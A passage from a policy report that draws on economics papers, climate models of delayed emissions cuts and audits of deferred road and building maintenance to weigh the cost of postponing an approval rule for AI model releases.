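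An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on the scale of the technology in each period. The company can choose any scale up to the ceiling without paying a tax. The ceiling never falls, and how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The right ceiling is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information.

The paper has no worked numbers, but a made-up example shows the idea. Suppose a company can release a model to a small group or to everyone, and cannot undo either release. There are two years to consider. If the model is good, society gains $1 billion a year from a small release or $10 billion from a full one. If it is bad, society loses $1 billion or $20 billion a year. The chance that it is bad is 40%. A year of small release reveals the truth, while a year with no release reveals it only one time in five. Ignoring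 discounting, the choices have these values to society:

- **Full release at once:** 2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20) = −$4 billion.
- **No release in the first year:** about $1.4 billion, because the regulator will probably still not know whether to allow a full release.
- **Small release, then full release if the news is good:** (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1) = $5.8 billion.

The best speed limit allows a small release in the first year and, only if the news is good, a full release in the second. The company would not choose this path on its own. If it receives all the gains but bears only a quarter of the harm, an immediate full release is worth $8 billion to it, while the gradual path is worth $6.4 billion.

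Koh and Sanguanmoo's main theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator does not, and no policy can do better than direct control. Any extra knowledge can only help, because the company likes risk more than society does and so will stay below the limit only for a reason that society would share. In the example, a company that secretly knew whether its model was bad would not release a bad one, and the expected value to society would rise to $6.6 billion.

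They also prove that, if the technology can have only a finite number of scales, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy that provides this guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to abandon. If the regulator kept the same ceiling but also paid companies to reach it, it would want to cancel the payment when a company stopped short, because stopping short often signals bad news. A policy that needs no binding promise is attractive in a democracy, where a new legislature can repeal what the last one passed. But the theorem covers only a regulator that still wants what is best for society and can still enforce the limit.

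Koh and Sanguanmoo remark that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. Scaling has been informative, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster reduce the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 18%. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where to set the speed limit now, who should decide and how to enforce it.

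### Why competing companies release too early or too late

When companies compete, the timing of each one's release also depends on what it expects the others to do. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that can each release a model now or test it for a period and then decide. The first to release has a larger market share later, because it collects more user data and customers find it hard to switch.

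In this example, a test always reveals whether a model is safe. A safe model earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 4.5 in liability, and each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. An untested release then loses 0.1 on average, and the two companies would earn more in total if both waited. Whether they wait depends on the advantage of going first. The table applies the paper's formula to these illustrative numbers, with both periods weighted equally and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' risks.

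| Market share the first company keeps | Gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release untested models |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both release, or both wait |
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |

At 60%, each company will wait if it trusts the other to wait. If it expects the other to release, it will release too, since they will share the market and each will bear only half the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. Races are also more likely when the companies' models are similar. If one model is safe, the other probably is too, so the companies expect to compete for the same customers later and have more to gain from a head start.

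Similarity between models can also make companies release too late. When tests are poor and the models are very similar, one company's release reveals a lot about the safety of the other's model. Each company would rather let its rival take the risk, so only one may release, or neither, even when they would earn more in total if both did. A government might mistake this delay for caution.

Making companies pay for harm corrects only part of the problem. In this model, the right liability for a single company is the harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company does, the company should pay for half the harm. Two companies could still race under that rule, because each would gain by going first. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation where policymakers cannot reduce the first-mover advantage.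 They also assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe model after one period without further harm. A company that had published the model's weights could not do that, so their analysis probably understates the harm from racing in that case.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a paper marked as preliminary, considers two competing companies whose models become better and safer the longer they spend in development. Suppose a model gets 63% of the way to full quality in its first year and the discount rate is 10%. By Qi's formula, a company with no rival would release it after about 29 months. If the company has a rival and the first to release takes 60% of the market, it would release after about nine months.

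A minimum standard can prevent this, because no company can gain by releasing before its model is good enough. A fixed waiting period, however, can make things worse. If every company must submit its model three months before release and cannot improve it in the meantime, each will submit three months earlier to avoid falling behind. The release date stays the same, but the model's quality falls from about 51% of the maximum to about 37%.

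An approval rule could have either effect, depending on whether officials apply a real standard or only make companies wait. Qi leaves out what reviewers might discover during the wait and assumes that more development always makes a model safer, though it may also make a frontier AI model more capable of harm. Qi's result is a good reason to attach a demanding test to any waiting period, but it does not prove that reviews are counterproductive.

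### How a growing industry gains political power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, agrees with Gans that policymakers learn about a technology mainly as people use it. Callander adds that an industry gains political power as it grows. Elected officials need votes, and an industry can help to deliver them in four ways:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain.
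- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for it.
- **Money:** how much it can spend on campaigns.
- **Coverage:** whether its voters live in places that matter under the electoral rules.

A policymaker who waits to learn the best rule may learn it only once the industry is strong enough to block it. Callander's cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the wealth of its largest companies to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle.

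Gans finds the argument for rapid adoption stronger when adoption is reversible. In Callander's account, the government becomes less able to reverse adoption as the industry grows, which weakens that argument. The risk of losing the power to act would therefore rise with adoption. In Pindyck's example, a 15% risk of this kind was enough to make waiting the worse choice.

If the harm comes to light at a rate of 20% a year and the government loses its power to act at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that the government learns of the harm while it can still act is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. If faster adoption doubles both rates, the harm comes to light sooner, but the chance is still 80%. It is also 80% if slower adoption halves both rates. To improve its odds, the government has to learn faster without helping the industry to grow, or stop the industry's growth from turning into political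 power.

Limited trials like those Guerreiro and colleagues propose would help with learning. For the other problems, Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes strong. In the United States, the industry would then need a Senate supermajority to overturn the arrangement. It might capture the agency instead, so the choice of staff and powers matters. He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with many jobs and a popular message. That might work, but the companies would surely fight it, so it too would have to happen early.

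The mechanism is weaker if the industry's wealth does not translate into votes. A very profitable company with a small staff in one city has money but not much else on Callander's list. Workers who have lost jobs to AI may also organise into a powerful interest group, and a visible accident could quickly turn the public against the industry. Callander says little about this, and he does not estimate how quickly a government loses control.

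He also describes a danger in acting early. The first companies to succeed can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach, and later companies may copy that approach to avoid a political fight they would lose. An approval rule written with the help of today's leading developers could protect those developers long after better methods exist.

### Waiting without preparing

Even if a government keeps its legal powers, it may be no better at using them after years of waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar problem for a business that can install an AI system now, run a small trial or wait. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI.

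A business's yearly gain from AI is its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the best available model. Skill starts at 0.8 and full installation costs 2. A business that waits will install the system only if quality reaches 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A trial raises skill to 1.2, so a quality of about 1.7 is enough. Quality starts at 1, and the business expects it to reach 1.8. If an installed system can use only a fifth of later improvements, the trial is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and immediate installation is worth −0.098. If it can use four-fifths, immediate installation is best, at 0.358.

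The business that waited has access to better models but is no more skilled at using them. An agency that waits for better safety tests without reviewing any models could end up in the same position. Trial reviews would give its staff practice at obtaining evidence from companies and judging it, even if the agency had no power to block a release. But Tewari finds that a trial is worthwhile only if the skills it builds remain useful later, and officials who had learned the peculiarities of one company's model might have to start again with the next.

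### Assumed numbers

Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% probability of disaster by doubling the median answer of about 10% in a survey of AI experts, because the survey asked only about existential risk. They chose the other risk parameters for illustration and acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values. Different values lead to very different advice. If a disaster would typically arrive within two years instead of 20, their formula gives full adoption after about 12 years instead of about 40. If the initial probability is 5% instead of 20%, it gives about 24 years.

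More elaborate models have the same limitation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies complete this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would extend it to 69 months. The 18 months is an input that Gan took, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that each company would choose to devote half its computing power to research, as the model already assumed. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces that choice. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, and they show what would be lost by racing if the scenario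 is right, but they are not evidence that companies are racing at that speed.

No model of this kind can show whether a government should adopt the approval rule this year. That depends on how many serious harms testers can find before release, how often anyone manages to withdraw a system people have come to rely on, and how quickly an industry's growth reduces a government's power to restrict it. None of these models estimates these quantities from data.

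## Climate models of the cost of delay

Climate economists have spent decades estimating the cost of delay, starting from measured quantities. Scientists know how much carbon dioxide is in the air, how much a power station adds and roughly how much warming follows. Economists can therefore compare a world in which governments acted in 1990 with one in which they waited until 2020. Nobody can make this kind of comparison for AI, but the climate results show which conditions make delay expensive, and some of those conditions may hold for AI too.

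### How a delay experiment works

Most of these experiments use an integrated assessment model, a set of equations that links the economy to the climate. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed. In DICE, the economy produces goods and emits carbon dioxide, which accumulates and warms the planet. The warming then reduces what the economy can produce. In each period, society can spend part of its output on cutting emissions, and a computer searches for the schedule of cuts that gives people the highest welfare over the whole simulation.

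To simulate delay, researchers hold emissions cuts at zero until a chosen year, after which the model can set them at any level. They then run the model again with cuts allowed from an earlier year, and the difference between the two runs is the cost of delay.

In such an experiment, an imaginary government does nothing for years and then, from the starting year, adopts the cheapest possible policy, knowing exactly how costs will develop. Like Pindyck's original example, the experiments leave out the chance that waiting makes a government less able to act.

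The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), a White House report, distinguishes two costs of delay. If a government adopts the same policy later, the planet warms more and the damage is greater every year from then on. If it still tries to meet the original target, it has to cut emissions faster, which costs more. Using Nordhaus's estimates, the council put the extra damage from 3°C of warming instead of 2°C at about 0.9% of world output a year.

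### With and without a temperature limit

Sanderson and O'Neill (2020) used DICE to study delays that had already happened. Their simulations begin in 1970 and run to 2150, with climate policy starting at various dates from 1980 onwards. They repeated each experiment with 1,000 combinations of assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, how expensive clean technology is and how much weight to give future generations.

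In one set of experiments the world had to stay below a fixed temperature:

| Limit | Peak yearly cost, 1990 start | Peak yearly cost, 2020 start | Cost of each further year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 15% of world output, in 2085 | 18%, in 2080 | $0.5 trillion |
| 1.5°C | 17% of world output, in 2070 | 35%, in 2035 | $5 trillion |

These figures come from the paper's abstract. The body gives lower peaks for a 2020 start: 16% under the 2°C limit and 25% under the 1.5°C limit, both with wide ranges. In both sets of figures, delay raises the peak more under the stricter limit.

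The other set had no limit, and the computer balanced the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Median spending on cuts hardly depended on the starting date, mostly because the best policy involved little spending before 2020. Delay instead led to more warming, and by 2020 each further year of delay added about $0.6 trillion to the present value of future damage.

A temperature limit makes delay much more costly only if the limit is close. A year of delay costs about as much under the 2°C limit as with no limit, but ten times as much under the 1.5°C limit.

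Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. A temperature limit works roughly like a fixed budget of emissions. Suppose the budget is 600 billion tons, the world emits 40 billion tons a year, and emissions fall in a straight line to zero once policy begins. If policy begins today, the world has 30 years to reach zero, and each year of delay shortens that time by two years. A five-year delay leaves 20 years, a ten-year delay leaves ten, and a fifteen-year delay uses up the whole budget.

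*Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) similarly finds, using a fuller model, that the cost grows faster the longer the delay lasts. In Sanderson and O'Neill's simulations, staying below 2°C required emissions to fall by 30% a decade between 2020 and 2040 if policy started in 2020, and by 45% a decade if it started five years later. For 1.5°C, the same delay raised the required fall from 70% a decade to 105%, which would mean removing more carbon dioxide from the air than the world emits.

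The results for the temperature limits also depend on how Sanderson and O'Neill represented those limits. They assumed no damage below the limit and damage rising to 100% of world output half a degree above it. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, likewise treats a tight temperature limit as equivalent to a damage function with a sharp kink. The $5 trillion is therefore the cost of delay only if the world must not cross 1.5°C under any circumstances. If crossing it is merely harmful, a government may do better to cross it and accept the damage.

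Governments have in effect done this. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tons and yearly emissions at 43.3 billion. By the arithmetic above, emissions would have to reach zero in less than seven years to stay within that budget. Nobody has spent 35% of world output on this, and nobody seems likely to. The delay will lead mainly to more climate damage rather than more spending on emissions cuts. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports the programme's estimate that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

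Delay is also more expensive under strict targets in other models. The Council of Economic Advisers collected 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations, each pair with the same target but different starting dates. On average, each decade of delay raised the cost of meeting the target by about 40%. For the loosest targets the increase was about 24%, although this estimate is based on few cases.

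The 40% figure is probably too low. The council's main analysis used only 58 of the pairs, leaving out those in which delay more than quintupled the cost or made the target impossible. An impossible target has no cost to include, so the average omits the worst results of delay. In one of the studies, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of meeting a strict target by 50% to 700%, depending on the model, and waiting until 2030 made the target impossible to meet.

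The cost of delaying the approval rule depends largely on whether delay could allow a comparable change that a later rule could not reverse. Publishing the weights of a model that can help someone build a biological weapon would be such a change. But if the quality of online information declined gradually, a government that acted late could probably still do much of what it could have done earlier.

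### How fast the cost grows

Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, used finance to study delay, treating carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative return and early emissions cuts as insurance against a bad outcome. In their model, passing a climate tipping point causes permanent damage. People in the model learn over time how fragile the climate is, and they are more averse to risk than in DICE.

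To measure the cost of delay, Daniel and colleagues set emission cuts to zero for the period of delay. They then calculated how much more people would have to consume during that period to be as well off as under the best policy. The increase was 11% of consumption a year for a five-year delay, 23% for ten years, and 36% for fifteen.

Daniel and colleagues concluded that the total cost of delay rises roughly with the square of its length. Doubling the delay about doubles the yearly loss, and people bear that loss for twice as many years, so the total is about four times as large. Their slides for the paper give totals of about $24 trillion, $100 trillion and $230 trillion for delays of 5, 10 and 15 years. They compared the five-year loss to a severe global depression.

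Later versions of this work give smaller figures. The newest, *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* by Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, estimates that a ten-year delay costs about 4% of consumption in each year of the delay, or about $3.6 trillion a year. That adds up to $36 trillion, roughly a third of the 2019 total.

The versions also differ on whether the cost grows with the square of the delay. In one, a five-year delay costs the equivalent of a single payment of $8 trillion, and a fifteen-year delay $19 trillion. Tripling the delay only somewhat more than doubles the cost because society catches up with higher carbon prices and deeper cuts once policy begins. The newest figures are the best to use for the size of the loss. Given these differences, the square law should not be treated as a general rule about delay, let alone about AI.

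All of these estimates depend heavily on the catastrophe the modellers assume. Daniel and colleagues describe one of their central assumptions, a planetary tipping point associated with 6°C of warming, as "at best unduly conservative" and "at worst arbitrary". Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen reject the 2019 paper's best-known conclusion, that the carbon price should start high and then fall. In *Commit to a credible path of rising CO2 prices*, they argue that the price should rise because damage grows with the economy, and that learning about the damage only slows that rise. If they are right, the insurance value of acting early is probably smaller than the 2019 paper suggested.

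In the argument about waiting for information, Pindyck's good news principle assumes that a government that waited can still respond fully to bad news. But in Daniel and colleagues' model, bad news is more costly if it comes late, because policy can do less about it by then.

*Adjusting 1.5 degree C climate change mitigation pathways* illustrates how much even a short delay can matter. In its simulations, several clean technologies grow more slowly than planners had hoped. If planners assume this slower growth from the start of 2023, the carbon price has to reach $850 a ton by 2030. If they adjust only in 2025, it has to reach $1,362, or $531 if energy demand is low. Keeping demand down therefore leaves a society better prepared for setbacks, even ones it did not foresee.

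### What half a policy achieves

The newest version of Daniel and colleagues' model also includes a government that acts early but does less than it should. This government cuts emissions by about 30%, roughly half the optimal cut, with a carbon price in 2025 of about $63 a ton instead of about $190. This avoids about two thirds of the loss from doing nothing.

The bargain is this good because the cheapest cuts come first. In the 2019 paper, the price needed to cut a share x of emissions is

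τ(x) = 314x^2.4

in dollars per ton. Adding up the cost of all the cuts from zero to x gives a total proportional to x^3.4, so cutting half as much costs only about 9% as much. The newest version uses a less steep relationship, since its carbon price falls by only two thirds when the cut is halved, but the same reasoning applies.

Early action by only some countries still reduces the cost of delay. In simulations described by the Council of Economic Advisers, the cost of meeting a strict target rises by 43% to 700% if every country waits from 2010 to 2020. The increase is 29% to 300% if the richer countries start in 2010 and the others join later.

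A partial approval rule could work as well as this if cheap checks caught a large share of dangerous models. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so halving emissions halves what goes into the air. But if an AI rule covered only half the developers, a single developer outside it could publish a model that causes a disaster, and approving safe models elsewhere would not offset the harm. For AI, a light rule for all frontier developers may therefore be better than a strict rule for some of them.

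### The argument for waiting in 1996

In 1996, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds made the classic case for cutting emissions later. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given concentration of carbon dioxide, and found that emissions could follow their usual course for some years if deeper cuts came afterwards. Clean technology would be cheaper by then. Power stations and factories also wear out, and replacing a coal plant at the end of its life costs much less than closing it halfway through.

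People who cite the paper in favour of waiting sometimes forget that it did not recommend doing nothing. Later cuts would be cheap only if somebody developed the technology in the meantime and worn-out plant was replaced with cleaner equipment.

Many later models contain the same argument in their assumptions. In Sanderson and O'Neill's simulations, the cost of the fallback clean technology falls to 36% of its 1970 level by 2010 whether or not anyone uses it, which is bound to make waiting look attractive. In reality, companies have little reason to develop clean technology without a market for it. The Council of Economic Advisers raised this objection to the case for waiting, and added that many improvements come only from experience in making and selling a product. It cited evidence that the US acid-rain rules of 1990 led to innovations that lowered the cost of cutting sulphur emissions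 from coal plants. The ozone treaty is also well known for encouraging substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

Daniel and colleagues allow for both possibilities. In the 2019 model, the cost of cutting emissions after t years is its original level multiplied by

(1 − 0.015 − 0.015X)^t

where X is the average share of emissions that society has cut so far. If society has cut nothing, the cost falls to 64% of its original level after 30 years. If it has cut 60% on average, the cost falls to 48%. Early policy therefore makes later policy cheaper, though even in this model more than two thirds of the fall would have happened anyway.

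The record since 1996 supports the reply, with some qualifications. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly make economic sense compared with fossil fuels. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. But countries that did little can buy the same cheap solar panels as countries that subsidised the industry when panels were expensive. So waiting for cheaper technology may have been good for a single country but bad for the world.

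A government that postpones the approval rule until better safety tests exist faces the same difficulty. Developers have some reasons to test their models anyway, but much less reason to produce tests that an outside assessor could rely on if no assessor will ask for them. Funding the tests directly would help, as public research helped with clean energy.

### Carbon lock-in

The long life of equipment is also a reason to regulate new plants early, although people often draw the opposite conclusion from the 1996 paper. A coal plant built this year may run for forty years, so a government that waits for old plants to wear out gains nothing if companies are building new ones in the meantime. The argument for letting existing plants finish their lives does not support delaying a rule about new ones.

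Gregory Unruh studied why economies kept using fossil fuels when alternatives existed, and called the problem carbon lock-in. *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy* summarises it as having technological, institutional and social forms. Mature fossil technologies improve and become harder to replace, governments write rules that suit these technologies, and people form habits around them. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, although researchers can partly measure carbon lock-in in tons of emissions.

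Some climate researchers estimate committed emissions, the emissions that existing equipment will produce if its owners run it for its normal life. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (Tong 2019) cites a 2010 estimate of roughly 500 billion tons for energy equipment that burns fossil fuels. Other researchers have looked for points of no return, after which building another fossil-fuel plant would break the 2°C limit.

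In *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C*, Trout, Muttitt and colleagues estimated that the oil fields, gas fields and coal mines already operating or under construction would lead to 936 billion tons of emissions. In October 2026, the campaign group Oil Change International put emissions from existing projects at nearly seven times the remaining 1.5°C carbon budget, in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget*. The ratio is so high partly because the remaining budget has shrunk.

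"Committed" is slightly too strong, because a government can close a mine or a power station early. The owners then lose money they had expected to earn, and they usually fight the decision. *The Costs of Delay*, a study of the United States by the think tank Energy Innovation, compared reaching the same climate goal with policies starting in 2021 or in 2030. The later start raised total spending on equipment, operations and fuel by nearly three quarters and forced more plants to close before they had paid for themselves.

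Cheap alternatives do not remove this problem. The Energy Transitions Commission reports that most new infrastructure in many regions is already clean, and that the difficulty is shifting to closing old assets, especially coal plants in Asia. A late policy can still influence what people build next but has much less influence over what they have already built.

The same distinction applies to the approval rule, which concerns new releases, so a hospital could keep using a model it already has. A government could leave existing models in use, as climate policy can let old power stations run until they are due to close, and still require approval for their successors. The disruption that withdrawing old models would cause is therefore a poor reason to delay the rule.

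### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate researchers can measure how much carbon dioxide has accumulated. The Global Carbon Project expects its concentration to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, and can calculate how much the world has added since the year before. AI has no equivalent measure. A government could count published models or the hospitals that use them, but it could not combine these counts into one quantity and calculate how much remains before some limit. Even with carbon dioxide measured, Daniel and colleagues' estimate of the yearly cost of a ten-year delay fell from 23% of consumption to about 4% between versions. Any single figure for AI is likely to be much less accurate.

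The climate models also rest on physics, which lobbying cannot change. More carbon dioxide causes more warming, although the Council of Economic Advisers put the likely warming from a doubling of the gas between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Estimates of the economic damage at a given temperature can differ by a factor of ten. For AI, even the direction of the effect may be unclear, since a more capable model may be better at helping both attackers and defenders.

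Not knowing where a threshold lies can be a reason for caution. The council imagines a tipping point known to be at exactly 3°C, in which case a government could let the temperature rise almost that far and then stop. If the tipping point is equally likely to be above or below 3°C, a government that stops just short of 3°C runs a large risk of having already crossed it, so it should stop earlier. The same reasoning would apply to AI if there were a quantity like temperature to measure and limit. The computing power that developers use for training is one candidate, but it is much less closely tied to danger than carbon dioxide is to heat.

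Energy equipment is replaced much more slowly than frontier models. A five-year delay is an eighth of the life of a coal plant that runs for forty years, while developers replace frontier models within months. This fast turnover can make delay less harmful for AI, because an approval rule adopted late would soon cover most of the models that companies run on their own servers. But several generations of models could also appear during a delay that a climate economist would consider short, and any weights published in that time would remain available. The climate estimate of 40% per decade therefore cannot be converted into a figure for AI simply by applying it to a shorter period.

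## Audits and accident reports on deferred maintenance

Buildings, roads and bridges give more direct evidence of what happens when governments put things off than climate economics does. An inspector can look at the neglected asset and an engineer can price the repair, while climate economists have to simulate the cost of delay.

Deferred maintenance is also the clearest case of a hidden liability, because a cash budget records the money an agency saves by skipping a repair but not the damage that follows. *Federal Real Property* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a warehouse in Suitland, Maryland, where the National Archives keeps records. Its managers have sought repair money for more than fifteen years. A temporary membrane put over the leaking roof in 2012 has worn out, so the whole roof now needs replacing.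 The leaks also caused mould, which cost about $1.3 million to remove in 2019.

Federal agencies have estimated their repair backlogs in their annual financial reports since fiscal year 1998, but in a supplementary section that auditors check less thoroughly than the main accounts. The estimates also depend on definitions. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's landlord, reported a backlog of zero for 2011 and $1.5 billion for 2012. The figure rose because the board that sets federal accounting standards had clarified that deferred repairs counted as well as deferred maintenance.

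### How fast the federal backlog grew

Marroni's *Federal Real Property* (2025), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that the maintenance backlog of the Defense Department and the civilian agencies rose from $171 billion in fiscal year 2017 to $370 billion in 2024, or about 12% a year. Military property accounts for most of it. GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026) puts the Defense Department's backlog at $285 billion in 2025. The armed services fund about 80% of their maintenance needs, below the department's 90% target, and the department has not fully assessed the resulting risks.

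Several factors besides the decay of neglected buildings contributed to the figure of 12% a year. Agencies told GAO that their budgets had been tight, that labour and materials had become more expensive, and that they had a lot of old property to look after.

The combined maintenance backlog of the four civilian agencies that GAO studied most closely rose by 83%, or about $22 billion, between 2017 and 2022. Over the same period, inflation reduced what a maintenance dollar could buy by about 26%, so the same repair cost about 35% more. If the agencies updated their prices in full, the backlog grew by only about 35% after inflation (1.83 divided by 1.35), or roughly 6% a year. For all civilian agencies together, the same calculation reduces a 58% rise to about 17%.

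Some of the remaining growth came from changes in how agencies counted. The Interior Department's estimate rose by 40% in one year, partly because it began to include design, compliance and construction management costs for national parks. GSA's estimate rose by more than 30% in each of two consecutive years after it re-evaluated its buildings. Better counting can reveal real liabilities, but it makes increases in the estimates poor evidence of how fast those liabilities grew.

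GSA's later figures show how widely estimates for the same buildings can vary. It reported a backlog of $3.1 billion for fiscal year 2022 and more than $17 billion in March 2025. A year later, the Public Buildings Reform Board's *The Cost of Inaction* (2026) put the figure at about $50 billion, after an outside firm re-estimated the repairs at eleven sample buildings. GSA's latest figure is $25.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Federal Building Selloff Faces $26 Billion Repair Hole* (2026). Eleven buildings are a small sample of nearly 2,000, and the board, which recommends properties for sale, wants GSA to shed most of them. But even GSA's own figure has grown about eightfold in less than four years, too fast for physical decay alone to explain.

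The board's projection is more doubtful than its estimate. It assumes that the backlog will keep growing at 27% a year, the recent average in GSA's figures, and reach $546 billion in ten years. Rebuilding everything GSA owns would cost about $160 billion, and somebody would surely demolish or sell the buildings long before repairs cost three times as much as new ones. Anyone who projects the cost of delaying an AI rule could make the same mistake by extrapolating a high early growth rate, which may mostly reflect better counting.

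### What agencies told Congress

GAO found in 2023 that the four agencies had not fully told Congress, which decides how much to spend on repairs, what their backlogs would cost. None separated work that its mission required from work that could wait. Three did not explain why their estimates changed from year to year, and none reported how much money or time it would need to clear its backlog. Officials said they left out the extra detail because nobody required it.

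The Office of Management and Budget partly fixed this in May 2024 by telling agencies to report more, and the Energy Department now divides its backlog by importance. According to GAO, only about 37% of the backlog's cost in 2025 was for assets critical to the department's mission. Congress could therefore learn little from the earlier total about how much of the work was urgent.

A government could publish a similar account of the AI decisions it has postponed, giving the reason for each delay, a date for reconsidering it and the public services that would struggle most to adapt to a later rule. It could not put a reliable price on each item, because a repair returns a building to a known condition and there is no equivalent condition to which a late AI rule would return society. The account would still show which delays were deliberate.

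### The shortfall on roads and bridges

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the national shortfall in spending to preserve roads and bridges owned by states and local governments. Few states report what their roads need, so Pew instead compared the value that roads lost each year through wear and age with what governments spent on preserving them. Spending fell short in every year from 2004 to 2023 except 2016, and the accumulated shortfall reached almost $105 billion.

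The yearly gap narrowed from $14 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023. Closing it would stop the backlog from growing but would not repair any of the roads already in it. Pew's figure measures the work that governments did not pay for, but not how much more that work will cost because they waited.

### Does $1 of upkeep save $6 to $14?

Advocates of road maintenance often give very high estimates of what it saves. *The Impacts of Deferred Maintenance*, a handout from Minnesota's Local Road Research Board for the state's legislators, says that $1 of maintenance could save $6 to $10. TSP2's *$1 in Pavement Preservation Saves $6 to $10 in Future Expenditures* traces the claim to a 1997 study by Michigan's transport department, which found preventive maintenance more than six times as cost-effective as rehabilitation and reconstruction. The figure of $14 may come from material such as City of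 Northglenn's *Why do we do Preventative Maintenance?* (2006). This slide gives a saving of $4 to $10, but adds that rehabilitation and reconstruction cost about 14 times as much per lane mile as preservation.

The ratio between the prices of two kinds of road work does not show how much the cheaper one saves, because a road that gets the cheaper treatment will need it again and will eventually need the expensive one too.

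The popular claim can still be about right for a single well-timed job. *The Impacts of Deferred Maintenance in Minnesota* (Fonseca-Sarmiento, Zeerak and colleagues, 2022) cites prices per lane mile of $2,211 for sealing cracks, which may add two years to a road's life, and $220,212 for milling and resurfacing. Resurfacing costs about 100 times as much, but sealing only postpones it by two years. At an interest rate of 4%, the delay is worth about $16,600, or $7.50 for each dollar spent on sealing.

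The ratio is much less believable for maintenance in general. Fonseca-Sarmiento and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by the consultancy Cambridge Systematics, which found that delaying pavement maintenance may raise costs by more than 20% over five years, and that an agency can wait two or three years without paying significantly more. A 20% increase over five years is about 3.7% a year, so a city that pays 4% interest on its debt would lose almost nothing by waiting, at least on its own costs. The Minnesota handout prints both claims on one page, although the 20% figure implies an extra 20 cents for each deferred dollar and the ratio implies at least $6.

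The Minnesota study also cites Geaslin's rule of thumb that the eventual cost of a deferred job is the square of its original cost. This cannot be a general law, because the result depends on the unit of currency. The square of $15 is $225, but the square of 1,500 cents is 2,250,000 cents, or $22,500.

*Consequences of Delayed Maintenance of Highway Assets* (NCHRP Report 859), published by the National Academies, sets out a more careful method. An agency first decides what condition it wants to keep its roads in and works out the cost. It then simulates the effects of doing the work late or not at all. In the examples, delay makes roads deteriorate, shortens their remaining life and raises later costs, but the summary gives no general savings ratio. An earlier National Academies review, *Public Benefits of Highway System Preservation and Maintenance* (2004), helps explain why. It found that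 researchers had not agreed on a model of how roads deteriorate, and that the effect of maintenance on the rate of deterioration was "not well documented".

In *Consequences of Delayed Maintenance of Pavement Networks*, Chang, Rodriguez and colleagues applied the newer method to three road networks over 20 years. The last column of the table sums their figures for what the agency spends and what it still owes at the end.

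| Condition at the start | All work done on time | Backlog if nobody does any work | Spending plus backlog if maintenance is two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $231 million | $479 million | $292 million |
| Fair | $325 million | $594 million | $402 million |
| Poor | $457 million | $647 million | $511 million |

Each dollar of deferred work leaves a backlog of $1.40 to $2.10. A two-year delay raises the total cost by 12% to 26%. In both cases the proportional increase is largest for the network that starts in good condition, because it can deteriorate the most.

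These are simulations, and they leave out the costs to drivers. *Economics of road maintenance* (Harvey, 2023), a modelling study for the Australian government, includes those costs and finds that delay can make the overall cost much higher. For an agency's own spending on a whole network, though, the evidence supports an increase of roughly 10% to 100%, not a sixfold one, depending on the length of the delay.

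### When a repair becomes a replacement

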